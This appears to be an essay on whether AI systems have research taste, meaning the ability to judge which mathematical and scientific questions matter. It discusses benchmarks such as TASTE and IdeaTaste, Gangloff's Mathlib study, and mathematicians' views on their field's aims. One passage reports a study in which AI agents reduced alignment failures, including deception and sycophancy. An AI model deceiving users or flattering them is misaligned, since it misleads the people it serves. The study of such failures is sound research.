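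No published example from 2026 clearly meets either condition. Chen and Jiang's problems meet the first fairly well, since the system wrote them from a list of topics, but there is no sign yet that other geometers are working on them. After only a few months, that doesn't show the problems are poor. Attracting a field's attention also takes more than a good question. Fajtlowicz spent years circulating Graffiti's conjectures and telling people which had been resolved, whereas a file of 665 unranked problems gives a busy geometer little reason to start reading.

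Yang-Hui He expected fully automated, non-trivial conjectures within a few years, and expected the difficulty to be selecting the ones that could guide mathematicians. He quotes Jordan Ellenberg, who helped solve the cap-set problem, as hoping that computers will do more than give answers: "I dream bigger. I want them to ask good questions."

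## How well AI judges which questions matter

The system that wrote the 665 problems in Chen and Jiang's collection didn't rank them, so a geometer has to find the good ones without its help. Ranking them would take research taste, the ability to judge in advance which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. This ability is separate from writing questions, because a system could produce a few excellent questions among hundreds of dull ones and be unable to tell them apart. Gowers's "nose" for whether a proof attempt is making progress is the same kind of judgment, applied within a single problem.

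A simple calculation shows how much judgment is worth. Suppose the quality of a system's questions is normally distributed, and the system writes n of them and keeps the one it rates highest. If it picks the better of two random questions with probability p, and its errors are also normal, then the correlation between its ratings and the true quality is

r = sin(π(p − 1/2)).

On average, the question it keeps is r · Mₙ standard deviations better than a typical one, where Mₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws:

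| Pairs judged correctly | Gain from keeping the best of 10 | Gain from keeping the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| 77% | 1.15 | 1.88 |
| 100% | 1.54 | 2.51 |

On average, a judge that is right 77% of the time picks a better question from ten candidates than a judge that is right 60% of the time picks from a hundred. The weaker judge would need more than 5,000 candidates to do as well.

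### What mathematicians single out

Gangloff, of the University of Ostrava, inferred what mathematicians find interesting from three sets of theorems that they single out in Mathlib. The sets barely overlap. The first contains the 3,205 theorems that contributors list as main results at the top of the files they write. The second comes from four lists of important theorems that curators maintain. The third contains the 1,684 theorems that contributors name in the accompanying comments, such as "Fermat's little theorem".

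Each of these practices counts as an "evaluator" c, which values a theorem x at

I_c(x) = w_c · φ(x).

Here φ(x) is a list of measurements, such as the length of the statement or the number of subfields that the proof draws on, and w_c is the weight that c gives to each. Nobody can observe these values directly. Gangloff assumes that evaluators are more likely to single out a theorem the more interesting they find it, and estimates the weights from their choices. The weights then split into two parts,

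w_c = w₀ + δ_c,

where w₀ is the average over all the evaluators and δ_c is whatever is peculiar to c. If every evaluator's choices are predicted nearly as well by w₀ as by its own weights, interestingness is largely shared. The rest, δ_c, is subjective.

The test is whether a predictor ranks a theorem that an evaluator singled out above another from the same subfield that the evaluator didn't. Random guessing gets 50% of these pairs right.

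| Predictor | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much later theorems use it | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| Length of the chain of results below it | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| Language model that reads the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| All features known once it is proved | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| These features and the language model | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

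Adding a theorem's later use to the other features improved the predictions by at most 0.3 points. So most of what this method can detect is already visible when someone proves the theorem, before anyone else has used it.

When the language model was also given the proofs, it matched the features on main results and named theorems and beat them by 4.5 points on curated lists. Gangloff attributes that lead to the model's knowledge of the canon, the results that mathematicians teach and survey as landmarks. The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from 2024, so current models would probably do better.

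Judgments of interestingness were largely shared across evaluators. On main results, the shared weights rank 75.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 78.3% for the evaluator's own weights. Guessing would give 50%, so the shared weights keep 91% of the signal above chance (25.8 of 28.3 points). They keep 99% for curated lists and 98% for named theorems. Theorems rank higher under the shared weights when their proofs are long relative to the statement and rest on a deep chain of results from several subfields.

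Giving each subfield, such as algebra or probability, its own weights did not improve the predictions. Individual authors have small but stable preferences of their own. The shared weights also predicted which theorems in Metamath, a separate formal library, appear on a well-known list of 100 theorems, almost as well as weights fitted to Metamath itself (76.9% against 77.8%).

Most of these pairs contained a prominent theorem and a routine one, and everyone involved had learned from much the same textbooks. The result therefore doesn't mean that two mathematicians will usually agree on which of two promising questions matters more.

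### Judgment or memory

Gangloff hid the theorems' names to make it less likely that a language model would rate a theorem from memory of its later success. A stronger check used 1,418 papers that appeared between November 2025 and August 2026, after the language models were released. The task was to identify which results the authors had stated in their introductions. The judge scored 2.7 points higher on these papers than on papers from 2010 to 2018, and the features scored 6.4 points higher. If the models had relied on memory, they should have done worse on the newer papers. Gaps in the older source files may explain the improvement, but the scores clearly don't depend on having read the papers.

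Predicting what other mathematicians will use is harder. In 59.1% of pairs of results from the same paper, the judge picked the one that later papers cited. Predictions based on whether the authors put a result in the introduction and whether they called it a theorem or a lemma were only slightly better, at 62.5%.

An open question also has no proof to measure. In the older papers, predictions from features of the statement alone were right for only 52.9% of pairs, while the language model was right for 66.9%.

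A mathematician posing a question must also choose among close variants of it. Gangloff took 1,467 theorems that people had singled out and had a language model write dull variants of them, such as special cases and weaker versions. With the trivial variants removed, the judge ranked the real theorem first in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for guessing. The features scored 62%, but mainly because the text before a theorem in its file leads up to that theorem. Without this clue, they did little better than guessing, and the remaining advantage didn't carry over to new types of variant.

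Definitions were harder still. The judge recognised a file's main definitions in only 54.9% of pairs, compared with 60.9% for the features and 67.7% for later use. A definition's value seems to depend on what people do with it, so a new framework would be hard to score when it first appears.

### Comparing proposals with what researchers did next

These theorems already had proofs, but for IdeaTaste, Zhong and colleagues had AI systems propose research that nobody had yet done. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals, drawing on the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. Some agents received only a description of the area, while others also got a topic, a map of the field or access to earlier agents' proposals. The researchers then compared the proposals with 11,566 papers that people published in those areas between January and August 2026.

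Another model compared each paper with the five most similar proposals on the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Rarer matches count for more, so if a fraction p of human papers match another human paper on some point, that point has weight −log₂ p. In machine learning systems, about 28% of papers share a problem with another paper and 4% share an approach, so a shared problem has a weight of about 1.8 and a shared approach about 4.6.

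Even the human papers matched each other only a little, scoring between 10.5% and 13.9% depending on the area. The AI proposals' scores averaged 18% of the human level for ideas and 26% for cited literature, and no group of proposals reached half the human level on either measure. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals helped only slightly.

A system with good taste can still score low, because the papers record what researchers did, not what they should have done. Funding, available equipment and fashion also influence which topics researchers choose. Suppose a field ought to pursue ten directions, but its researchers pursue six of those and six others that are only fashionable. A system that proposes all twelve of their directions scores 100%, while one that proposes the ten worthwhile directions scores only 50%. The first system would also have added nothing, since researchers were going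 to do that work anyway.

Zhong and colleagues found that models that matched more human ideas did not always write better proposals. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest average rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the models that matched the fewest, but it got the highest rating of any model, 46.9. The human papers got 49.5.

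Eleven reviewers produced these ratings for 96 proposals and 96 papers without being told which were which. Zhong and colleagues used the ratings to help test whether proposals that matched no human paper were overlooked opportunities. These proposals scored 46.6 for expected success, compared with 54.2 for those that did match a paper, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that they are mostly weaker directions. The conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is not strong. The overall ratings of the two groups hardly differed (37.9 and 39.2), and expected success is only a prediction. Reviewers also identified the proposals as AI-written 86% of the time, which may have influenced their scores.

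The AI proposals matched the problems people chose more closely than the approaches they took. One 2026 paper, for example, is about models made of many "experts", only a few of which run at a time. The computer wastes time fetching experts from memory when they are needed. The paper's solution was to retrain the model to reuse recently fetched experts. An AI proposal for the same problem was to predict which experts would be needed next, without changing the model. This counts as a mismatch, although it isn't obviously a worse idea.

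None of the six models was among the strongest available in 2026, and stronger ones seem to have the opposite weakness. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, cite analyses that put AI's "experimental research taste" above a human expert baseline. But in their own test, which compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist, the newest models designed better studies but "mostly fail to pick better questions". One eminent researcher's published work is a very high standard, though, and political science is far from mathematics.

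### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests a model's judgment by showing it two AI safety research proposals and asking it to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. The model does not have to generate any proposals itself.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% among revised judgments that researchers held with strong confidence. The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. For these pairs, other researchers gave the same proposal the higher score an estimated 77% of the time.

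Baig and colleagues also classified the causes of disagreement in the recorded discussions. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, in 23% the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would generalize, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Much of what looks like a difference in taste is therefore a mistake or a factual question that an experiment could settle.

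Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, with 60%. All the others scored within two standard deviations of chance.

With n independent pairs and a score of p, the 95% interval is roughly p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n):

| | Score | Pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 92 | 50% to 70% |
| Human researchers | 77% | 85 | 68% to 86% |
| Difference | 17 points | | 4 to 30 points |
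| Guessing | 50% | 92 | 40% to 60% |

The gap between people and the best model is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. It is less clear that Fable 5 has any taste at all. If 19 models had preferences unrelated to the experts' or to each other's, the best of them would have about a 40% chance of scoring 60% or more. One reason to think it wasn't luck is that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time.

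The true intervals are wider than these, because the 92 pairs reuse only 50 proposals, some of them up to ten times. A test would need about 194 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a judge that is right 60% of the time from one that guesses.

Some of the models' errors look fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also favoured whichever proposal better answered the original prompt, despite instructions not to focus on this. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same prompt, hiding the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points.

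The human standard also has a weakness, which is that the researchers had little time. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, a total of ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for people or models to form "a considered opinion".

Other tests suggest that models tend to approve research ideas they should reject. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B accepted every machine-learning proposal that experts considered sound but rejected only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A harsher prompt mostly made the model stricter: it rejected 55.6% of the unsound proposals, but also about a quarter of the sound ones.

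A judge can also look accurate by giving everything an average score. Suppose people rate three proposals 2.5, 3 and 3.5. A judge that gives each a 3 is off by only a third of a point on average, but its scores don't show which proposal is best. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's scores were closer to a human panel's than an individual reviewer's were, with an average error of 0.48 against 0.57. But the paper warns that AI judges may reproduce typical human scores without consistently separating strong proposals from weak ones.

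People also struggle with close comparisons. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students compared AI proposals with proposals derived from human papers. All three agreed on no more than 12% of the pairs, and the students preferred the AI proposal in about half of the comparisons.

### Ideas that a benchmark can test

AI systems have done much better at another part of safety research, reducing failures that can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten such failures to reduce, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, and the strongest methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted.

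This is compatible with poor taste, because benchmarks can measure how well each method works. An agent can try 100 ideas and keep the one with the best result, even if it couldn't have predicted which would succeed. That puts it close to the bottom row of the first table, where selection is perfect. Good ideas help, but an agent can make up for mediocre ones by testing many. TASTE has no such measurements, because nobody carried out the proposed research.

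People had also already decided that these ten failures mattered and chosen how to measure them. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a LessWrong forum post, frmsaul (2026) argues for handing such "number-go-up tasks" to AI, and adds that human researchers "still have to decide which metrics are worth maximizing and why".

### How far this carries over to mathematics

The exact scores from computer science, AI safety and political science don't carry over to mathematics, because whether a model gets 60% or 80% depends heavily on how different the two options are. Baig and colleagues compared proposals that had all survived several rounds of filtering. Gangloff's higher figures come from an easier comparison, so they can't show that models have better taste in mathematics.

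The models' biases are more likely to carry over to mathematics. A preference for whichever option comes first isn't specific to AI safety, and a model that approves nearly every machine learning proposal may well approve nearly every conjecture. Chen and Jiang's evaluator accepted a geometry problem as "deeply open" although part of it followed from a 1974 result.

An important advantage in mathematics is that AI systems can now answer many of the questions they generate. A system could try to prove or refute each candidate, look for a trivial counterexample and see what would follow if the statement were true. This would remove many bad questions within hours, whereas testing a safety proposal may take months of experiments. But a question that survives this filter might be deep, or it might be as unimportant as asking for a remote digit of π, and someone still has to judge which.

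There is very little direct evidence on how well models judge which questions matter. Kambhamettu and colleagues found 9 matches out of 12 for pairs of conjectures, which gives a 95% interval of about 43% to 95%. That range includes the score expected from guessing, Fable 5's score on TASTE and the experts' score.

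## Who decides which questions a research field needs

Even a perfect judge of questions would have to know what the questions are for. Bessis thinks it would be rational to spend $10 billion on computing to solve the equations for containing plasma if this brought fusion power closer, even if nobody understood the solution for a century or two. He wouldn't say the same about the Riemann hypothesis. An engineer can use an answer that nobody understands, but most people who worked on the Riemann hypothesis wanted to understand the primes.

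Whether a field needs a question depends on the field's aims. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao lists several aims of mathematicians, including solving problems, building theories, understanding the world, training students and creating works of lasting beauty. Matilde Marcolli, whom Baez (2026) quotes with approval, tells mathematicians to forget the famous conjectures and look for the mathematics "that lives only inside you". Whether an AI system can list better questions hardly matters to someone with that aim.

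### Ability and choice

A simple formula separates the part of question-asking that takes ability from the part that is a choice. Suppose the answer to a question would bring understanding worth u and practical benefits worth a, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A field that gives understanding a weight w between 0 and 1 values the question at

V = w · u + (1 − w) · a.

A question with u = 8 and a = 1 is then worth more than one with u = 3 and a = 9 whenever w is above 8/13, or about 0.62. Estimating u and a takes ability, and an AI system could become better at this than anyone. But the estimates don't determine w, and two equally able mathematicians can disagree about what w should be.

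The choice of w matters most between two good questions that serve different aims, and less when one question is better by every standard. For example, no value of w makes the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π worth finding, because u and a are both close to zero. Gangloff found that mathematicians largely agree on which theorems stand out from routine ones, which suggests that they share many of their aims.

In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026), Hadari and Koberda build on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who described a mathematical practice as having five components: its language, accepted statements, forms of reasoning, important questions, and standards and goals. On this account, a field progresses when the whole practice changes for good reasons, and accepting more statements isn't enough.

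Hadari and Koberda propose an experiment that could show how much the questions mathematicians ask depend on human choices. Researchers would build communities of AI systems with different concepts, abilities and values, and compare the mathematics each community develops. If very different communities kept arriving at the same questions, those questions would depend less on human taste. However, systems trained on human mathematics might agree only because they shared that training.

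### A perfect predictor of interest

Suppose an AI system could predict perfectly how interesting mathematicians will find any question. If it only forecasts what they will work on next year, it reports the field's questions, as a pollster reports voting intentions. But it could also search for new questions that mathematicians would find interesting once they saw them. Such a system could have produced Weil's conjectures in 1948, a year before Weil published them. It would be odd to call this reporting, because the field did not yet have those questions.

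A system that perfectly predicted which questions interest mathematicians would still share their blind spots. It would rank a valuable question low if they would wrongly dismiss it. To do better, it would have to predict what they would think of the question after working on it for years, which is much closer to predicting its value.

Publishing a forecast can also change what happens. Suppose a field can move in direction A or direction B. Half of its mathematicians will choose whichever direction the system predicts will be more popular, and the others will split evenly. A published forecast that 75% will choose A would then come true, but so would a forecast that 75% will choose B. Accuracy therefore can't determine which forecast to publish, and whoever decides helps set the field's direction.

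So the system can produce questions, but they become the field's questions only when mathematicians start working on them. The same was true of Weil, who wrote down his conjectures but couldn't make anyone work on them.

Litt imagines a similar machine, which knows what mathematicians find interesting, answers many of their most pressing questions and asks more fundamental ones. He thinks human mathematicians would still be needed, because the machine wouldn't by itself produce human understanding of its answers. This follows if human understanding is one of the aims of mathematics, but someone who only wanted the answers would have no reason to agree.

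### Whether to build the profession on AI's weaknesses

Litt says AI systems are arguably worse than people at asking questions. But he calls it unwise for universities to respond by rewarding mathematicians who do it well, because models improve much faster than universities adapt. The best score on the Leipzig benchmark more than doubled in about four months, while a doctoral student who starts now will probably finish around 2031. If models remain weak at something, he writes, mathematicians can adjust later.

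In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Etingof and Gerovitch, both at MIT, expect that people will still be needed to "formulate and prioritize questions", even if AI becomes so strong that human participation in research hardly matters. They concede that AI may eventually do this better than people too. Their stronger argument is that mathematics is also part of human culture, which can't exist without people who understand it and explain it to others.

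They want the profession to care less about who published a theorem first and more about understanding, judgment and communication. Hiring committees would rely more on talks, discussions and oral examinations. This proposal mostly avoids Litt's objection, because an oral examination shows what a person understands whether or not an AI system understands more. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) makes a related point about choosing questions and directing a research programme, which people could still do even if AI systems did so too.

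In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), Mark Braverman of Princeton argues that deciding which questions are worth talking about is a central part of a mathematician's job. AI can help explore and evaluate the options, he writes, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*". Etingof and Gerovitch treat setting priorities as a skill at which AI might overtake people, while Braverman treats it as a responsibility that people would keep even if AI proposed better questions.

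Braverman therefore defends moving the goalposts. He writes that if someone invented alchemy at noon, nobody would blame appraisers when the price of gold collapsed by dinner. That is a good reason for mathematicians to value proofs less once they are easy to produce. But it doesn't answer Häggström's complaint, which was about people who change the test of creativity after an AI system passes the old one. Mathematicians may change what they value, but a claim about what AI can do needs a fixed test. Braverman's argument also doesn't support the claim that AI is weak at asking questions, since it would hold equally if AI were better at it.

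It is less clear who counts as "us". Braverman estimates the research community in American universities at roughly 8,000 people, and wants mathematicians with different aims to argue their cases and let the community decide. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) argues that mathematicians have never shared this influence equally, because the people who completed the last step of a major open problem got to judge the importance of everything else. In *Fast math/slow math* (2026), Antieau points out that mathematicians are paid partly to educate engineers and scientists, so people outside the field have some claim to influence too. An engineer might reasonably choose a lower w than a number theorist.

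Bessis agrees with Braverman that every choice of problems is subjective, including the Millennium Prize Problems. But he sees "an objective dimension to mathematical subjectivity", because the contemporaries of Newton and Leibniz could tell that calculus was a major advance. He expects machines to surpass people eventually at every kind of mathematical creativity, including concept-building, though he wrote in April that this was not a straightforward continuation of current trends. He advises telling the public plainly that theorems were always a proxy for understanding.

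### Whether answers could use up the questions

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration that Tao posted on 11 September, 25 Fields medallists make the same distinction between solving problems and understanding. They write that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, and that other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. They warn that mass-producing answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They add that years of training have taught people to formulate new questions, and that this may stop if AI produces the results directly.

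Bessis describes how solving problems has kept producing new questions. One mathematician states a problem, another develops a concept, and a third notices that the concept solves the problem. The third, when writing up the solution, usually introduces new concepts and open problems.

A field will eventually run out of worthwhile questions if r, the average number of new ones that come out of each solution, stays below 1. Suppose a field has 1,000 worthwhile questions and researchers answer 100 a year. If r is 0.5, the field loses 50 questions a year and runs out in 20 years. If r is 1.2, it gains 20 a year. Answering questions ten times as fast would empty the field in two years when r is 0.5, but would make it grow ten times as fast when r is 1.2. Nobody appears to have measured r for solutions by people or by AI.

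Five days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) wrote that settling the problem would not radically change weather prediction, because engineers already know how well their simulations work. He saw much of the problem's value in the progress mathematicians would make by solving it, and worried that a mostly AI-generated solution might spoil it "as a source of further advances".

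The result led to new work. The proof that OpenAI's method needs an external force prompted specialists to ask whether every blow-up needs one. One example can't show that r is above 1, but it is evidence against the view that AI solutions leave no further questions.

A second danger is that people may lose their reason to explain a result once someone else has the credit for it. The company Math Inc produced 200,000 lines of Lean code for Maryna Viazovska's sphere-packing theorems while volunteers were working on a formalization that others could build on. The volunteers could still turn the code into well-organized library mathematics, but Bessis writes that there was "no social reward left" for doing so.

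### How an old proof leads to new questions

Someone who understands a proof can change part of the theorem and see where the argument fails. One example is the proof that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, such as 3, 7 and 11. Given any list of such primes, 4 times their product, minus 1, also leaves remainder 3. Numbers that leave remainder 1 have products that leave remainder 1, so at least one prime factor of the result must leave remainder 3. That factor can't be on the list, because dividing the result by any listed prime leaves a remainder. For example, 3 and 7 give 4 × 21 − 1 = 83, which is a new prime that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4.

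The same argument, with 1 added instead of subtracted, fails for primes that leave remainder 1, because two numbers with remainder 3 can have a product with remainder 1. For example, starting from 5 gives 4 × 5 + 1 = 21, which leaves remainder 1, but its factors 3 and 7 both leave remainder 3. This suggests asking whether there are infinitely many primes with remainder 1, and then which remainders work for divisors other than 4. Dirichlet's theorem answers the general question, and its proof needs very different methods.

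Knowing only that the original theorem is true would not have shown anyone where the difficulty lay. Tao similarly argues that an author's apologetic remark or unusually careful lemma shows readers where the hard part is, and that AI-written proofs can remove these signs by making every step look equally easy.

In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can use elsewhere. In the past, nobody could produce a very long logical proof without grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true, so a logical proof was usually intelligible too. De Toffoli and Duede say that a problem isn't really solved until it has both kinds of proof.

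This is a demanding use of "solved". The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis let mathematicians drop an assumption from many other theorems on the day it was certified, although nobody had explained the argument in full. People can also experiment with Lean code by weakening a lemma and seeing which later steps stop compiling, a mechanical version of the test with remainders. But in 17 million lines, the list of broken steps could be too long for anyone to find a question in it. Hadari and Koberda write that finding out why the argument works, and where else its ideas might lead, was a separate task that began after certification.

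### Three results, from readable to Lean-only

On 20 November Tao listed three new results "in decreasing order of how 'digested'" they were, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Euler equations in the first row of this table describe a fluid without internal friction:

| Result | Written proof | What a reader can learn so far |
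|---|---|---|
| The Euler equations can blow up without an external force | A human-readable paper | The full argument |
| The Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an external force | A paper that still needs a proper write-up | The general strategy |
| The generalized Riemann hypothesis | None, only Lean code | A short outline of the approach |

All three have Lean proofs, so the order doesn't reflect which is most likely to be correct. For Navier–Stokes, the strategy is to compute an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then prove that an exact solution exists close to it. A specialist who knows this can already ask whether the same approach works for other equations. For the Riemann hypothesis, Tao's first impression was that the proof draws on the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. In his letter, Alpöge adds that the argument descends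 from Stepanov's proof of the hypothesis's counterpart for curves in finite number systems. It repeatedly uses the "theta lift", which turns one highly symmetric function into another. That gives specialists a starting point, but they still have to work out from the Lean code how the steps fit together.

Alpöge worked on all three with a lot of help from AI, so heavy use of AI doesn't have to produce a proof that nobody can read. Tao expects the Riemann proof to take some time to digest, but points out that a human author can at least help.

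Tao's August essay describes five stages for a solution: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, getting other mathematicians to absorb and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. The Riemann proof has been through the first two. His rule of thumb is that a result isn't ready to publish until its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof no person can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. He considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable. AI depends on it too, since the theories in its training data came from centuries of this work.

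### How mathematicians divide the work with AI now

In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (2026), the blogger dynomight estimates that AI makes them about 50% more productive at mathematics, although it can often do in minutes what used to take hours. This is one person's impression from October. The overall gain is smaller because the work also includes thinking of theorems, writing and reorganizing, and AI is still bad at some of that work. Dynomight compares this with a trip from London to Rome, where a plane ten times as fast would still leave the traveller waiting at the airport.

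If AI makes a share f of the work k times as fast, total output per hour rises by a factor of

S = 1 / (1 − f + f/k).

With S = 1.5 and k = 60 (an hour's work in a minute), f is about 0.34, which would mean AI has sped up only about a third of dynomight's work. Doing that third instantly would hardly increase the speedup. To triple output, AI would have to take over at least two thirds of the work. Dynomight doesn't say whether thinking of theorems is among the parts AI does badly, so the estimate isn't evidence that AI is poor at asking questions. Dynomight also expects that having to understand the mathematics will limit the speed, however good AI gets.

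Pixton (2026), a mathematician at the University of Michigan, had a similar experience in August. AI sped up activities that had never taken much of Pixton's time, and it had begun to improve Pixton's own understanding, but only slightly. Others were more impressed. In an interview published in December 2025, the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription, but by August he said the best models surpassed him on some tasks, according to Jiang and colleagues. In *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, writes that the systems he has used are "already producing beautiful new ideas".

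Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, in a report that Tao (2026) quotes in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, expects human expertise to remain essential for identifying promising questions and providing key ideas. Sahai's experience does not fit easily with that expectation. If AI systems already provide some of the ideas, they may come to provide some of the questions too.

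According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Gowers suggested in July that mathematicians might "make a selection from a vast sea of AI-generated mathematics" and write books about it. They would no longer need to pose or answer the questions, but they would still decide which ones other people hear about. Gowers also fears the loss of the community of human experts, and without it few people could make the selection.
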